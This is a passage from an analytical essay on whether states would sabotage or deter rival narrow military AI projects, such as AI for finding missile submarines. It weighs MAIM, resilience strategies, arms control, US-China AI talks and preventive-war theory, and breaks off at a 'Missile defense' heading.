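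If MAIM rests on disruption, though, states must be able to disrupt rival projects. One defender of MAIM, commenting below Wildeford and Delaney's essay, wrote that states can cripple rival projects that require "vast centralization of compute". Hendrycks and Khoja similarly point to data centers containing billions of dollars of hardware. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argue that a standoff based on sabotage stays stable only while states can easily see and disrupt one another's projects. They think states probably can for now, because frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips. A specialized detector may never need that many. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes alone and become dangerously unstable. Deterrence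 against a small, well-hidden project might depend on that threat from the start.

The claim that MAIM does not need attribution holds for denial but not for punishment. To respond to punishment, the rival has to know who is imposing it and what it must stop doing. If a small project recovers from sabotage so easily that the deterring state turns to punishment, attribution becomes necessary.

In a later review, Delaney put numbers on the broader argument. He gave a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he saw a 60 percent chance that China would sabotage American projects enough to delay them by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Together, these give a chance of about 25 percent, which is substantial for a critic of MAIM to concede. For a narrow project, the 70 percent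 would usually be far too high, since few narrow tools could leave a great power almost powerless. If it were 10 percent and the other estimates stayed the same, the result would be about 4 percent. The United States might back down more readily over a narrow project, but even if it were certain to do so, the result would be only 6 percent.

### The cost of giving up

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise a simpler objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. A state that halts its own AI development, they write, faces "essentially the same costs" as one that suffers an attack, because it loses the program either way. If it continues, it has a chance of escaping sabotage. Stopping saves only the money it has not yet spent.

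This objection is especially strong when the project is cheap, because the rival has little left to spend on it. It is weaker if an attack would destroy more than the project. For example, a rival that trained its submarine finder in a large commercial data center would lose little by canceling the work, but a missile strike might destroy the whole data center. The threat would then work largely as punishment, with the risk of escalation that Abecassis describes.

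Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop every project, for example by forcing the rival to spend money on protection. They also doubt that any state would pursue dominance regardless of the consequences if it anticipated such a response. Against a narrow project, the main benefit would probably be time. A navy that delayed a rival's submarine finder by two years could use them to make its submarines quieter or change how they patrol. But it could gain the same time by sabotaging the project in secret, without announcing a threat. The delay is therefore a reason to sabotage narrow projects, but it does little to show that the threat would deter anyone.

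Rehman and colleagues also fear that states would attack too early on poor intelligence, and Mazarr repeats their warning of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja respond that this danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. That may be true of superintelligence, which could alarm rivals even without an announced policy of sabotage. Their argument is much less convincing for submarine detection, where a threat to attack laboratories would create a danger that navies have so far avoided.

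## The case for restraint and resilience instead of sabotage

A navy that fears a rival's submarine finder can make its submarines quieter without attacking anyone. If that works, the finder will be much less useful even if the rival completes it. Researchers at RAND have proposed two strategies that apply similar reasoning to AGI and superintelligence. Both would make states harder to defeat, so they would have less to fear from a rival's progress and less reason to attack its projects.

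### The AGI Rideout strategy

Frelinger and Mueller published their "AGI Rideout" strategy in April 2026 as an alternative to an all-out race for AGI. States race because they expect the first to build AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. According to *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous review of the strategy, Frelinger and Mueller consider this expectation dangerous even if it is mistaken, because a state that fears permanent inferiority may sabotage or attack the leader. They also object that the case for racing requires five assumptions to be true: the United States reaches AGI first, the advantage comes quickly, it lasts, rivals do not attack in the meantime, and society copes with the disruption. To use invented figures, if each assumption had an independent 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true would be about one in three.

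In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it and still being able to respond. Frelinger and Mueller want the American AI industry to be able to do the same. The review mentions hardening facilities, spreading them out, keeping spare capacity and protecting key staff. A rival would gain little by striking an industry that could soon recover. They also want the United States to develop ways to counter the weapons that rivals build with AI. A country that can counter a new weapon has less reason to attack the laboratory working on it, and the rival has less reason to start a war while its advantage lasts. Under this rideout strategy, the United States would not slow American AI research or try to win the race.

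The review describes two new government bodies to support this work. A National Intelligence Center for AI would watch for destabilizing applications, and a Strategic AI Response Agency would help produce countermeasures quickly. Because Rideout focuses on applications, it is easier than MAIM to extend to narrow projects, although that extension is an inference. American officials would need to learn that a rival was developing a system to find submarines and prepare countermeasures, but they would not have to decide how close the rival was to AGI.

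The reviewer thinks Frelinger and Mueller contradict themselves by doubting that states can tell when a rival is nearing AGI while expecting intelligence agencies to spot dangerous applications early enough to respond. The objection is fair, especially for a small secret laboratory. But a mistake does less harm under Rideout, because a state that acts on a false report wastes money on quieter submarines instead of attacking a harmless laboratory.

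The reviewer also doubts that Rideout would be relatively cheap, as Frelinger and Mueller claim, because dispersing and protecting data centers would take money and engineers away from AI research. The reviewer warns, too, that Beijing might see these measures as preparation for a bid for dominance. Supporters of MAIM have a different reason to object, because a country that protected its AI projects this well would end the standoff that Hendrycks and colleagues want to preserve.

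### Mutual promises not to attack

Mazarr, writing in early 2026, calls his strategy "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally commit not to preempt each other's AI progress, and Washington would make the commitment public doctrine. The two countries would work together against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would also avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggest it wants to subjugate others. Mazarr concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to be enough, so he treats the promises as a base for further confidence-building measures.

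The rest of Mazarr's strategy does not depend on trust. He wants better intelligence on Chinese AI and enough investment to keep the United States from falling decisively behind. Above all, he wants resilience, both in the AI industry and in society. He would hide and disperse AI facilities, protect critical infrastructure, and prepare the country to keep working when some of its systems fail.

Mazarr thinks restraint is feasible because he expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, sooner in some domains than in others, so that no single step would give a country a comprehensive advantage. He also thinks the case for MAIM exaggerates the danger of weapons that could disarm a rival. But if progress is uneven, AI may well become superhuman at one military task long before most others, and a system that found submarines would be enough to endanger Britain. Mazarr cites biology,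 scientific discovery and strategic decision making as fields too complex for AI to transform quickly. Picking out submarines from sensor data may be easier, within the limits set by ocean physics.

His proposed commitment would also be harder to keep for a narrow weapons project. Taken literally, a promise not to preempt "AI progress" would bar a navy from sabotaging a laboratory that was learning to find its submarines. Governments might more readily promise to spare commercial data centers, but that would not settle whether they could sabotage weapons laboratories.

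### Countering one tool at a time

A narrow tool does one job, so a state can prepare a defense against it. Quieter submarines are harder to find with sonar. Extra mobile launchers and decoys give a tracking system more to follow, and patching software closes the flaws that an intrusion tool exploits. Hendrycks and Khoja worry that each response would be out of date before it was ready, but this applies mainly to a rival with superintelligence, which could keep producing new weapons.

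Countermeasures can deter by denial. If quieter submarines reduce the expected value of a submarine finder below its cost, the rival has no reason to build one. The navy can do this without setting a red line or knowing where the laboratory is, but it has to know roughly how the finder works, because a quieter engine doesn't help against a system that looks for traces on the surface in satellite images.

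Time is often the obstacle. Programmers can write a software patch in days, but a hospital or power company may take months to install it. Submarines take far longer to replace. Britain began building its next class of missile submarines in 2016 and expects the first to enter service in the early 2030s. A rival could retrain its finder on recordings of the new submarines much faster than Britain could design another class. Changing patrol routes is quicker and cheaper but may not be enough. If the navy learns of the finder two years before it works, quieter submarines will probably arrive too late, but with ten years' warning the navy might get much of the work done.

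Countermeasures can also cost more than the tool they are meant to defeat. Suppose a state buys 200 decoy launchers for 1 unit each, and the rival spends 50 units training its tracking system to tell them from real ones. The state has spent four times as much and gained little, because software that recognizes one decoy recognizes all the others of the same type. The state would have to keep varying the decoys. More real launchers would avoid that problem, but they are expensive and the rival may see them as an arms buildup.

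Some of this spending is useful even if the feared weapon never appears. Brian Jackson of RAND argues that resilience could become a source of national advantage as damaging AI incidents grow more common. His argument applies well to network security, since patching a hospital's software also protects it from criminals, but less well to decoy launchers, which have no comparable peacetime use.

### Negotiated limits on military AI

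States could also agree not to build or use certain tools. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) draw on nuclear treaties, which limited the weapons that made the superpower standoff unstable. A ban on AI that hunts missile submarines would have the same purpose. They define military AI arms control as diplomatic frameworks that limit dangerous military uses of AI, and they give MAIM as a prominent example, even though MAIM relies on the threat of sabotage.

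Fujimoto and Benz, of the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, take three reasons for pessimism about AI arms control from an article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments built the first nuclear weapons. AI is digital, and advances can come from small laboratories and computing clusters. It also changes so fast that a treaty might be obsolete before diplomats finish it. The first reason matters less for a submarine finder, because a navy would probably run or commission the project. The second matters more, and inspectors have no generally accepted way to establish what an AI system can do. The outlook for arms control is poor even where inspection is well understood. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

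Fujimoto and Benz accept that it may be too early for binding limits on AI. In the meantime, they point to confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through transparency and cooperation. For example, two navies might tell each other which kinds of decisions they allow AI to make.

Many proposed limits apply to weapons that act without human control. Fujimoto and Benz cite Simmons-Edler and colleagues, who want to ban the use of autonomous weapons independently of humans. A system that finds submarines and only reports their positions to an officer would comply with such a ban but could still expose every submarine in the fleet.

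### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* describes this as the only concrete understanding on AI the two countries had reached before the new round of talks. The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

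Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University, recounts in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Xiao thinks practical cooperation can exist alongside competition. An American participant in unofficial talks between Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution similarly said in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) that the talks rest on mutual interest, not trust.

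The September agreement, which followed Xi's state visit to Washington, is the best documented. Both governments published it, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. They establish a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and provide for a channel for communicating about incidents. The Chinese text schedules the next exchange for November, while the American one says it will happen by November. The American text calls the technology "super intelligence", but this is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the dialogue need not be limited to superintelligence as Hendrycks and colleagues use the term. Nothing in the quoted wording excludes narrow systems.

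Neither quoted text defines an incident, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that American officials had earlier proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Such a channel might help a government explain that a failed training run was an accident, or ask whether a rival had caused it. A government could also use it to threaten sabotage, so the channel could serve MAIM as well as Mazarr's strategy.

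Washington has kept its commitments modest. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said after the September agreement that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". A source told Reuters (via ThePrint) that Washington also feared a future Chinese model that could conduct cyberattacks as well as Mythos, an advanced model made by the American company Anthropic. This fear is close to the concern about narrow intrusion tools, although Mythos is a general model.

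The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety, shortly after Washington tightened limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither government had explained how this would work when Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) appeared more than a week later.

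The September commitments are therefore written down but vague, and the military understanding from Shenzhen rests on Bessent's account. Even a binding version would restrict how armed forces use AI without stopping them from developing it. A navy could keep working on its submarine finder as long as an officer decided whether to fire.

### Whether rivals would comply

Hendrycks and Khoja answered their critics before Mazarr made his proposal, but their position suggests a reply to it. A promise of restraint gives a rival no reason to comply if breaking it brings no penalty, and the threat of sabotage is supposed to supply that penalty. Without one, a government could sign an agreement against hunting missile submarines, continue in secret and gain an advantage over a partner that kept its word.

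A mathematical model from RAND gives this reply some support by suggesting that states' incentives will continue to favor accelerating AGI development. In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the reasoning for such a race as a Prisoner's Dilemma, the game Root also used, and then argue against that reasoning. The payoffs, which only rank the outcomes, are 3 each if both sides hold back and 2 each if both race. If only one side races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

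Countermeasures can change that ranking. Suppose racing means building a submarine finder, and quieter submarines reduce the payoff of building one alone from 4 to 2.5 while raising the other side's from 0 to 1.5. A state that expects its rival to hold back now prefers to hold back too, because mutual restraint is worth 3 and building alone is worth 2.5. If it expects the rival to build, it still prefers to build, because building is then worth 2 and holding back is worth 1.5. Assurances now have some value, since each government mainly needs to believe that the other will hold back. Under the original payoffs, a state that believed its rival's promise to hold back would still have been tempted to build.

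The defenders' reply is also weaker against Rideout than against a treaty, because quieter submarines help a navy whether or not its rival complies with any agreement. A promise not to attack falls between the two, because breaking it with a missile strike on a laboratory would be obvious, but breaking it with covert sabotage might not be.

Restraint is least adequate for a country like Britain if a rival will soon be able to detect its submarines and it has no time to replace them. The rival's promise not to develop that ability would be worth little without a penalty for breaking it. But Britain could use sabotage as the penalty only if it discovered the violation and could reach the laboratory, and a rival determined to cheat would try to prevent both.

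## When a state would choose to attack early

Even if Britain found the laboratory and could reach it, an attack would be puzzling. Fighting destroys things both sides value, so some settlement should usually leave both better off. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gave two main reasons why states fail to reach such settlements. They may hide how strong or determined they are, so that the other side offers too little. Or they may not trust each other to keep a deal both would like, because no higher authority can enforce it. Fearon calls the second reason a commitment problem, and it is the standard explanation of preventive war.

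### Promises a rising state cannot keep

*Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, a post by a Yale political scientist on the blog Political Violence at a Glance, explains why a declining state might attack early. The rising state would like to guarantee that it won't exploit its future strength, and the declining state would like to accept. But both know the guarantee will be worthless once the rising state is dominant, so the declining state may fight while it is still stronger.

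Suppose, with invented figures, that two states dispute territory worth 100 a year. The declining state has a 70 percent chance of winning a war now, and the war would destroy a fifth of the territory's value. Fighting is then worth 56 a year to the declining state and 24 to its rival, so both would prefer any split that gives the declining state between 56 and 76. But the rival is working on a weapon that will reverse the odds, after which the declining state could expect only 24 to 44. The rival could offer it almost everything this year, but that would not make up for many years of smaller shares. If the weapon raised the rival's chance of winning only from 30 to 40 percent, later settlements would still give the declining state 48 to 68, and it might do better by waiting.

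Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that large, rapid shifts in power explain preemptive attacks as well as preventive wars. He also described a separate cause of war, in which a state may attack because deterring its rival year after year would cost more than trying to remove the threat. Keeping submarines quiet is one such recurring cost. If it were 3 a year indefinitely, an attack with an expected cost of 10 would cost less than four years of deterrence. But attacking would cost more than deterrence if the rival rebuilt its submarine finder every two years and the navy had to attack each time.

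Most narrow projects shift power less, and less suddenly, than superintelligence would, so they leave more room for a bargain. A tool that abruptly exposed a country's only nuclear forces would be an exception.

A finished tool creates a related danger because it could reward striking first. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Two navies that could each sink the other's missile submarines by striking first would be in a similar position. In Fearon's model, peace can hold only if the advantage of striking first is smaller than the two sides' combined costs of war. If the side that strikes first wins 70 percent of the time and the side that waits wins 30 percent, the advantage is worth 40 percent of the stakes, and war costs of 10 percent for each side are too low to keep the peace. The damage from a nuclear war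 would normally far exceed the value of any prize, so the tools would have to remove most of the expected retaliation before the navies had a similar incentive to strike first.

### When nobody is sure that power is shifting

In these examples everyone knows what is coming. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro dropped that assumption in *Known Unknowns* (2014). They argue that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investments that a government chooses to make, rather than from economic growth. If rivals could see such an investment clearly, they would threaten war and the government would not make it. The danger comes from investments that a government can hide until the weapon is ready. Rivals who fear a hidden program may attack without conclusive evidence. Their example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

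Their argument supports MAIM where projects are easy to see. A threat to attack an enormous data center might work without an attack. A project to detect submarines in a naval laboratory is closer to the case of hidden projects, where a state may attack a rival that has no such project. Debs and Monteiro also find that the more effective preventive attacks are, the more likely states are to launch them against rivals that are not arming.

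### A simple rule for attacking

A rough rule shows why. It is a simplification for illustration and does not come from Fearon or Powell. A state should attack a suspected project if

q × s × L > C

where q is the chance that the project is truly dangerous, s is the chance that sabotage stops it, L is the loss the state avoids if it does, and C is the expected cost of escalation. Intelligence agencies would have to estimate q, past sabotage campaigns offer some guide to s, and C depends partly on who else uses the target.

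If s is 0.5, C is 10 and L is 100, the expected benefit of attacking is 50 times q, which exceeds C only when q is above 20 percent. If L is 1,000, the threshold falls to 2 percent. A state that attacked projects just above the first threshold would hit about four harmless projects for every dangerous one, and at the second threshold it would hit about 49. Debs and Monteiro found that better sabotage makes this problem worse. If s rose to 1, the first threshold would fall from 20 percent to 10, so the state would attack on weaker evidence.

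The rule is also easy to abuse, because anyone can imagine a larger L. Fearon makes a similar complaint about AGI in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). If AGI could do anything the laws of physics allow, he writes, the only rational policy would be to try to destroy all work on it immediately. He thinks its likely military effects are much smaller, mainly because nuclear-armed states would remain very dangerous to invade, and he sees no case for preemptive attacks. The loss from a narrow project is harder to exaggerate. A system for finding submarines could at worst find all of them, and a government can put some limit on the harm that would do.

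Several things are missing from the rule, and most of them weaken the case for attack:

- **Delay.** Sabotage may only postpone the loss. If postponement saves the state a quarter of an L of 100, the threshold rises from 20 percent to 80.
- **Repeated attacks.** If the state needs three attacks, at a cost of 10 each, to have the same even chance of success, q must exceed 60 percent.
- **Higher stakes for both sides.** A rival will usually fight harder for a more valuable project. If C rises to 100 when L rises to 1,000, the threshold is 20 percent again, and the larger danger no longer justifies acting on weaker evidence.
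- **Waiting.** Suppose L is 100 and q is 30 percent. Attacking now has an expected net benefit of 5. If the state could learn the truth within a year and attack only a dangerous project, the expected net benefit would be 12. Waiting would remain the better choice unless the year's delay cut s from 50 percent to below about 27.

The rule also compares attacking only with doing nothing. In the last example, new patrol routes that cost 3 and avoided 60 percent of the loss would have an expected net benefit of 15, three times that of attacking at once.

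The main worry on the other side is that C may be very low. If C were 1 instead of 10, the threshold for an L of 100 would be 2 percent. Karl Mueller, one of the RAND critics of MAIM, points out in the same collection that some ways of attacking AI require very little investment, so even a tiny chance of success may be tempting. He warns that limited or hidden attacks can look safer than they are, because a small conflict can grow into a large one. A leader who counted only the resources used in the operation, and not this risk of escalation, would set C far too low.

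### What leaders believe

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study focused on AGI, Burdette and Demelash (2025) conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong essay, is more pessimistic. It applies Fearon's two explanations to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war before any state builds it, mainly because of the commitment problem.

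Burdette and Demelash's framework has four variables: the kind of power shift leaders expect, how well preventive measures would work, the downsides of those measures, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes their finding that the odds of attack are highest if leaders believe AGI will bring "explosive growth and decisive military advantages". The odds also rise if leaders expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever develops AGI first.

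The case for attacking a narrow tool early is weak on most of these variables. The tool will not make a whole economy grow explosively, and its military advantage may last only until the other side adapts. The second and third variables correspond roughly to s and C. Because a small laboratory is cheap to rebuild, s may be low. C depends on the site. Attacking an isolated naval laboratory would spare civilian users, though the rival might still treat it as an attack on its armed forces.

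The fourth variable may matter most for narrow weapons. A state could use AGI to grow richer and put pressure on its rivals without fighting, while a submarine finder is valuable mainly in a war or in threatening one. Suppose the finder would do the other side 1,000 units of harm if war came. If that side's leaders put the chance of war at 10 percent, L is 100 and the threshold for attack is 20 percent. If they are sure war is coming, L is 1,000 and the threshold is 2 percent, even though the finder is the same. Mueller gives the example of Japan in 1941, whose leaders were in this frame of mind and entered a disastrous war out of strategic desperation.

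The finding about monopolies applies to some narrow AI systems more than others. A state that already had AGI might expect it to help with the attack and with handling the consequences. A system for finding submarines would not help sabotage a laboratory, but a powerful network intrusion tool might, so its owner could be tempted to use it against rivals that were building their own.

If beliefs matter this much, talking about AI's power becomes risky. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes that leaders need to know how powerful AI may become, but that advisers who convince them also make an attack more likely. He says most people would reply that leaders should be informed anyway, but he doesn't think this fully solves the problem. Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell AGI's military potential, although he concedes that companies seeking investment have strong reasons to oversell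 it. A navy asking for money to build a submarine finder has a similar incentive to exaggerate, and foreign intelligence services may believe its claims.

Mueller also doubts that China would necessarily want to stop American progress. It might prefer to let American companies do the pioneering work and then copy it, and sabotage would then destroy what it hoped to steal. This argument may be even stronger for a submarine finder, because a navy that stole a copy would learn which traces its own submarines leave. It would learn much less by wrecking the project without copying it.

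### RAND's models and an exercise

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model the decision to race. Two countries with identical payoffs and the same information choose simultaneously between careful and accelerated development. Exactly one gets AGI first and receives A, while the other receives B. If either accelerates, both lose c because the AGI is riskier. If only one accelerates, the careful country has a probability x, below one half, of getting AGI first.

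A country gains by accelerating against a careful rival if (0.5 − x) × (A − B) is greater than c. For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25, the left side is 20. If c is 10, both countries accelerate, although both would do better if neither did. If c is 30, a country prefers to be careful if it expects its rival to be careful, but it will still accelerate if it expects the rival to. Abraham and colleagues therefore stress shared beliefs about the danger and ways to verify what the other side is doing.

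Neither country can attack the other in this model, so it helps explain why dangerous projects begin but not when someone would sabotage them. Its assumptions also fit a submarine finder badly. Abraham and colleagues assume that the second country still gains something because it can adopt the technology later, but a country whose submarines were suddenly exposed would suffer a loss, which widens the gap between A and B. The shared cost would be close to zero, since a submarine finder is unlikely to escape control or help terrorists, and both differences favor racing.

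Root does include sabotage, and in his basic game both sides choose it. Repeated play makes competition worse in his analysis, but Abraham and colleagues find that countries investing round after round can sustain restraint if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. Fearon's gunslinger example suggests that repetition cannot restrain a player who expects to eliminate the other in the first round, because nobody would be left to retaliate. Most narrow tools would leave the loser able to respond, so rivals would have more reason to hold back than in a race for a weapon that disarms the loser.

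In RAND's Two Moonshots exercise, which Predd and colleagues ran six times, participants played advisers to an American president. They first read intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had crossed what it considered the AGI threshold and asked the government for support.

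The participants spent much of their time on questions that correspond to q and L. They debated whether the technical claims were true and how the United States would suffer if China came first. They also wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether a first mover's advantage would last. They often recommended investment and looser energy regulation. Those who expected such an advantage favored a more aggressive response, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing.

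This fits Burdette and Demelash's finding about beliefs, though advice in a fictional crisis is only weak evidence of what a president would do. The scenario also began with a clear report of a gigantic program, whereas an intelligence service that suspected a narrow project might have little evidence beyond some unusual purchases and a few researchers who had stopped publishing.

### The American debate over China's bomb

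The United States faced this kind of decision in the early 1960s, as China worked toward its first nuclear weapon. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed the debate from declassified documents in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000–01). President Kennedy saw a Chinese bomb as a grave threat, and officials studied options ranging from covert sabotage to air strikes. In July 1963 Kennedy told Averell Harriman, his negotiator in Moscow, to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against the Chinese program or accept American action against it, but Khrushchev was not interested.

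The following year Robert Johnson, an analyst on the State Department's Policy Planning Council, argued that a small Chinese arsenal would barely change the balance of power. He did not think it justified an attack that would do great political damage or carry serious military risks. An attack might also only delay the program, since China could rebuild and American intelligence might have missed important sites. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, preferring to let China carry out its first test, which took place on October 16.

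American officials had little doubt that China was trying to build a bomb, so q was close to 100 percent. They still rejected an attack because they judged the other terms unfavorable. In invented figures again, an attack with a 30 percent chance of preventing a loss of 30 is worth only 9 even if q is 100 percent, which is less than a C of 10. Kennedy had been more interested in attacking because he expected a much greater loss. Later events, including President Nixon's visit to Beijing in 1972, fit the analyst's view better than Kennedy's.

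Most narrow AI projects would give a state weaker grounds for attack than China's nuclear program gave the United States, because the evidence would be poorer and the weapon less destructive. But a country whose nuclear weapons are all at sea might have more reason than most to attack a project that could locate submarines. The United States could tolerate a Chinese bomb partly because its own arsenal was large and secure, and a submarine finder would make a sea-based arsenal less secure.

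The advisers made an exception if the United States were already fighting China for some other reason, in which case they expected to seriously consider attacking the nuclear facilities. A laboratory working on submarine detection might be in similar danger at the start of a war, when the attacker would already have accepted many of the consequences of escalation.

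## AI that threatens nuclear retaliation

Attacking a laboratory that is developing AI to find submarines makes sense only if the laboratory might succeed. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, think nuclear deterrence will probably survive AI. In their interview with 80,000 Hours, they describe three ways an attacker could take away a rival's second strike. It could destroy all of the rival's nuclear weapons at once, which strategists call a splendid first strike. It could disable the networks that carry the order to retaliate. Or it could build missile defenses good enough to stop whatever the rival still launched.

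In a splendid first strike, the hardest weapons to find are submarines and truck-carried missiles, because they move. AI adds little to the search for missiles in fixed silos.

### Finding submarines

Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly search for submarines by sound. Modern submarines are very quiet, and growing ship traffic is making the ocean noisier. Stefanick (2025) notes in *Undersea nuclear forces* that submarines are so hard to detect that they occasionally collide, as a British and a French one did in the Atlantic in 2009.

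AI could pick out faint sounds that human analysts miss. It could also combine sonar with other data, such as small disturbances in the magnetic field and the surface wakes that satellite radar sometimes detects. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) found that AI that processes passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound, is the only technology at the center of this debate that improves detection. He calls the improvement evolutionary and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades. In a talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, he explained that quantum sensors and better acoustic sensors do not solve the problems that limit detection today, while satellites and lasers would need implausibly large advances.

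False alarms limit how much better software can help. Stefanick, who has worked on undersea warfare since 1985, explains that operators have to make a detector less sensitive to keep false alarms down, and it then misses faint submarines. Suppose AI software judges a million sounds an hour and mistakes background noise for a submarine only once in 100,000 times. It would still report about 240 false submarines a day. If false alarms become too common, tracking software can lose the real submarines, however much computing power it has.

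The software also needs sensors in the right places. Underwater drones have limited endurance, cannot communicate far without giving themselves away, and would often have to work in waters where the other navy could disable them. Stefanick expects that any network big enough to threaten American missile submarines would be visible well before it worked, giving the United States time to prepare jamming and decoys. A decoy can be as simple as an underwater loudspeaker playing a recording of a submarine.

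Other researchers expect more from the technology. The Australian National University's *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* (2020) judged that nuclear-armed submarines are likely to lose their advantages over about 30 years. An article from City St George's, University of London, suggested that by the 2030s sensors may make the oceans as transparent as radar made the skies in the 20th century. China already has a program called Transparent Ocean. Graham and Singer's *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* describes it as a five-layer network of sensors across the western Pacific, from the seabed to space.

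Such a network may not threaten anyone's second strike. Russia and China keep their missile submarines in bastions, which are defended waters close to home. Stefanick points out that sensors there help a navy detect foreign submarines that come to hunt its own. American missile submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometers of ocean elsewhere. Sabotaging Chinese sonar software might therefore damage a system that protects China's ability to retaliate, and so make Chinese leaders more afraid of a first strike.

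### Why most of a fleet is not enough

Winter-Levy says one missile submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker would want to sink every submarine. Suppose a state has ten at sea and the attacker has a 90 percent chance of finding and destroying each. If the chances are independent, the chance of destroying all ten is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent. If the chance for each submarine is 99 percent, the chance of destroying all ten is about 90 percent.

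| Chance of destroying each submarine | All of 1 | All of 5 | All of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 95% | 77% | 60% |
| 99% | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% |

Stefanick gives a more realistic example, in which ten attack submarines search for five missile submarines. The searchers know the five patrol areas, and nobody tries to stop them. After 60 days, they have about a 10 percent chance of having found all five. After 180 days, they have a 95 percent chance of having found any given submarine, but only a 77 percent chance of having found all five. Even under these favorable assumptions, the search is far too slow for a sudden strike on all five.

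The calculations assume that the attacker's success against each submarine is independent of its success against the others. In practice, the same software would search for all of them, so one flaw or one new kind of decoy could hide the whole fleet. Suppose that the system gives the attacker a 99 percent chance against each submarine on 80 percent of days, and a 54 percent chance on the rest. The average is still 90 percent, but the chance of destroying all ten is now about 72 percent instead of 35, because on a good day the attacker succeeds almost everywhere at once. The chance that four or more submarines survive also rises, from about 1 percent to about 15.

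An attacker would benefit greatly from knowing whether a given day was good or bad for an attack, but it cannot rehearse sinking another country's fleet. The defender can make bad days more likely by saving new decoys for a crisis. It can also send different types of submarines to different waters, so that no single method finds them all. The attacker also has to time its strikes well, because sinking one submarine too early might warn the rest.

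### Tracking mobile launchers

A tool for tracking mobile launchers would need less new equipment. According to Winter-Levy, the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can process, and pictures of Chinese launchers on parade could help train software to recognize them. AI could then greatly reduce the area an attacker would have to search and bomb. This tool is closer to being only software than any of the other projects, and a rival might not notice when it began to work.

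An attacker that finds a launcher still has to hit it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that the launcher can move while the report reaches a commander and the missile is in flight. A truck driving at 40 kilometers an hour could be up to 20 kilometers away after half an hour. If it can go in any direction, the attacker would have to destroy an area of about 1,250 square kilometers, compared with about 140 after ten minutes. Faster analysis shortens only the part of the delay before the attacker fires. The defender can also make its launchers drive faster, and doubling their speed quadruples the area.

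Many other countermeasures are simple. A state can cover roads with netting, hide launchers in tunnels or build decoys. In a crisis it could attack the satellites that track its launchers, although that would be provocative.

Mobile launchers are most exposed when they are not moving. According to Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Russia and China normally keep theirs in garrisons and send them out only when they raise the alert level. An attacker that struck without warning would not need AI to find them there. The tracking tool matters once the launchers have left, so it would weaken the protection that a state is most likely to rely on when it fears an attack.

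### Missile defense

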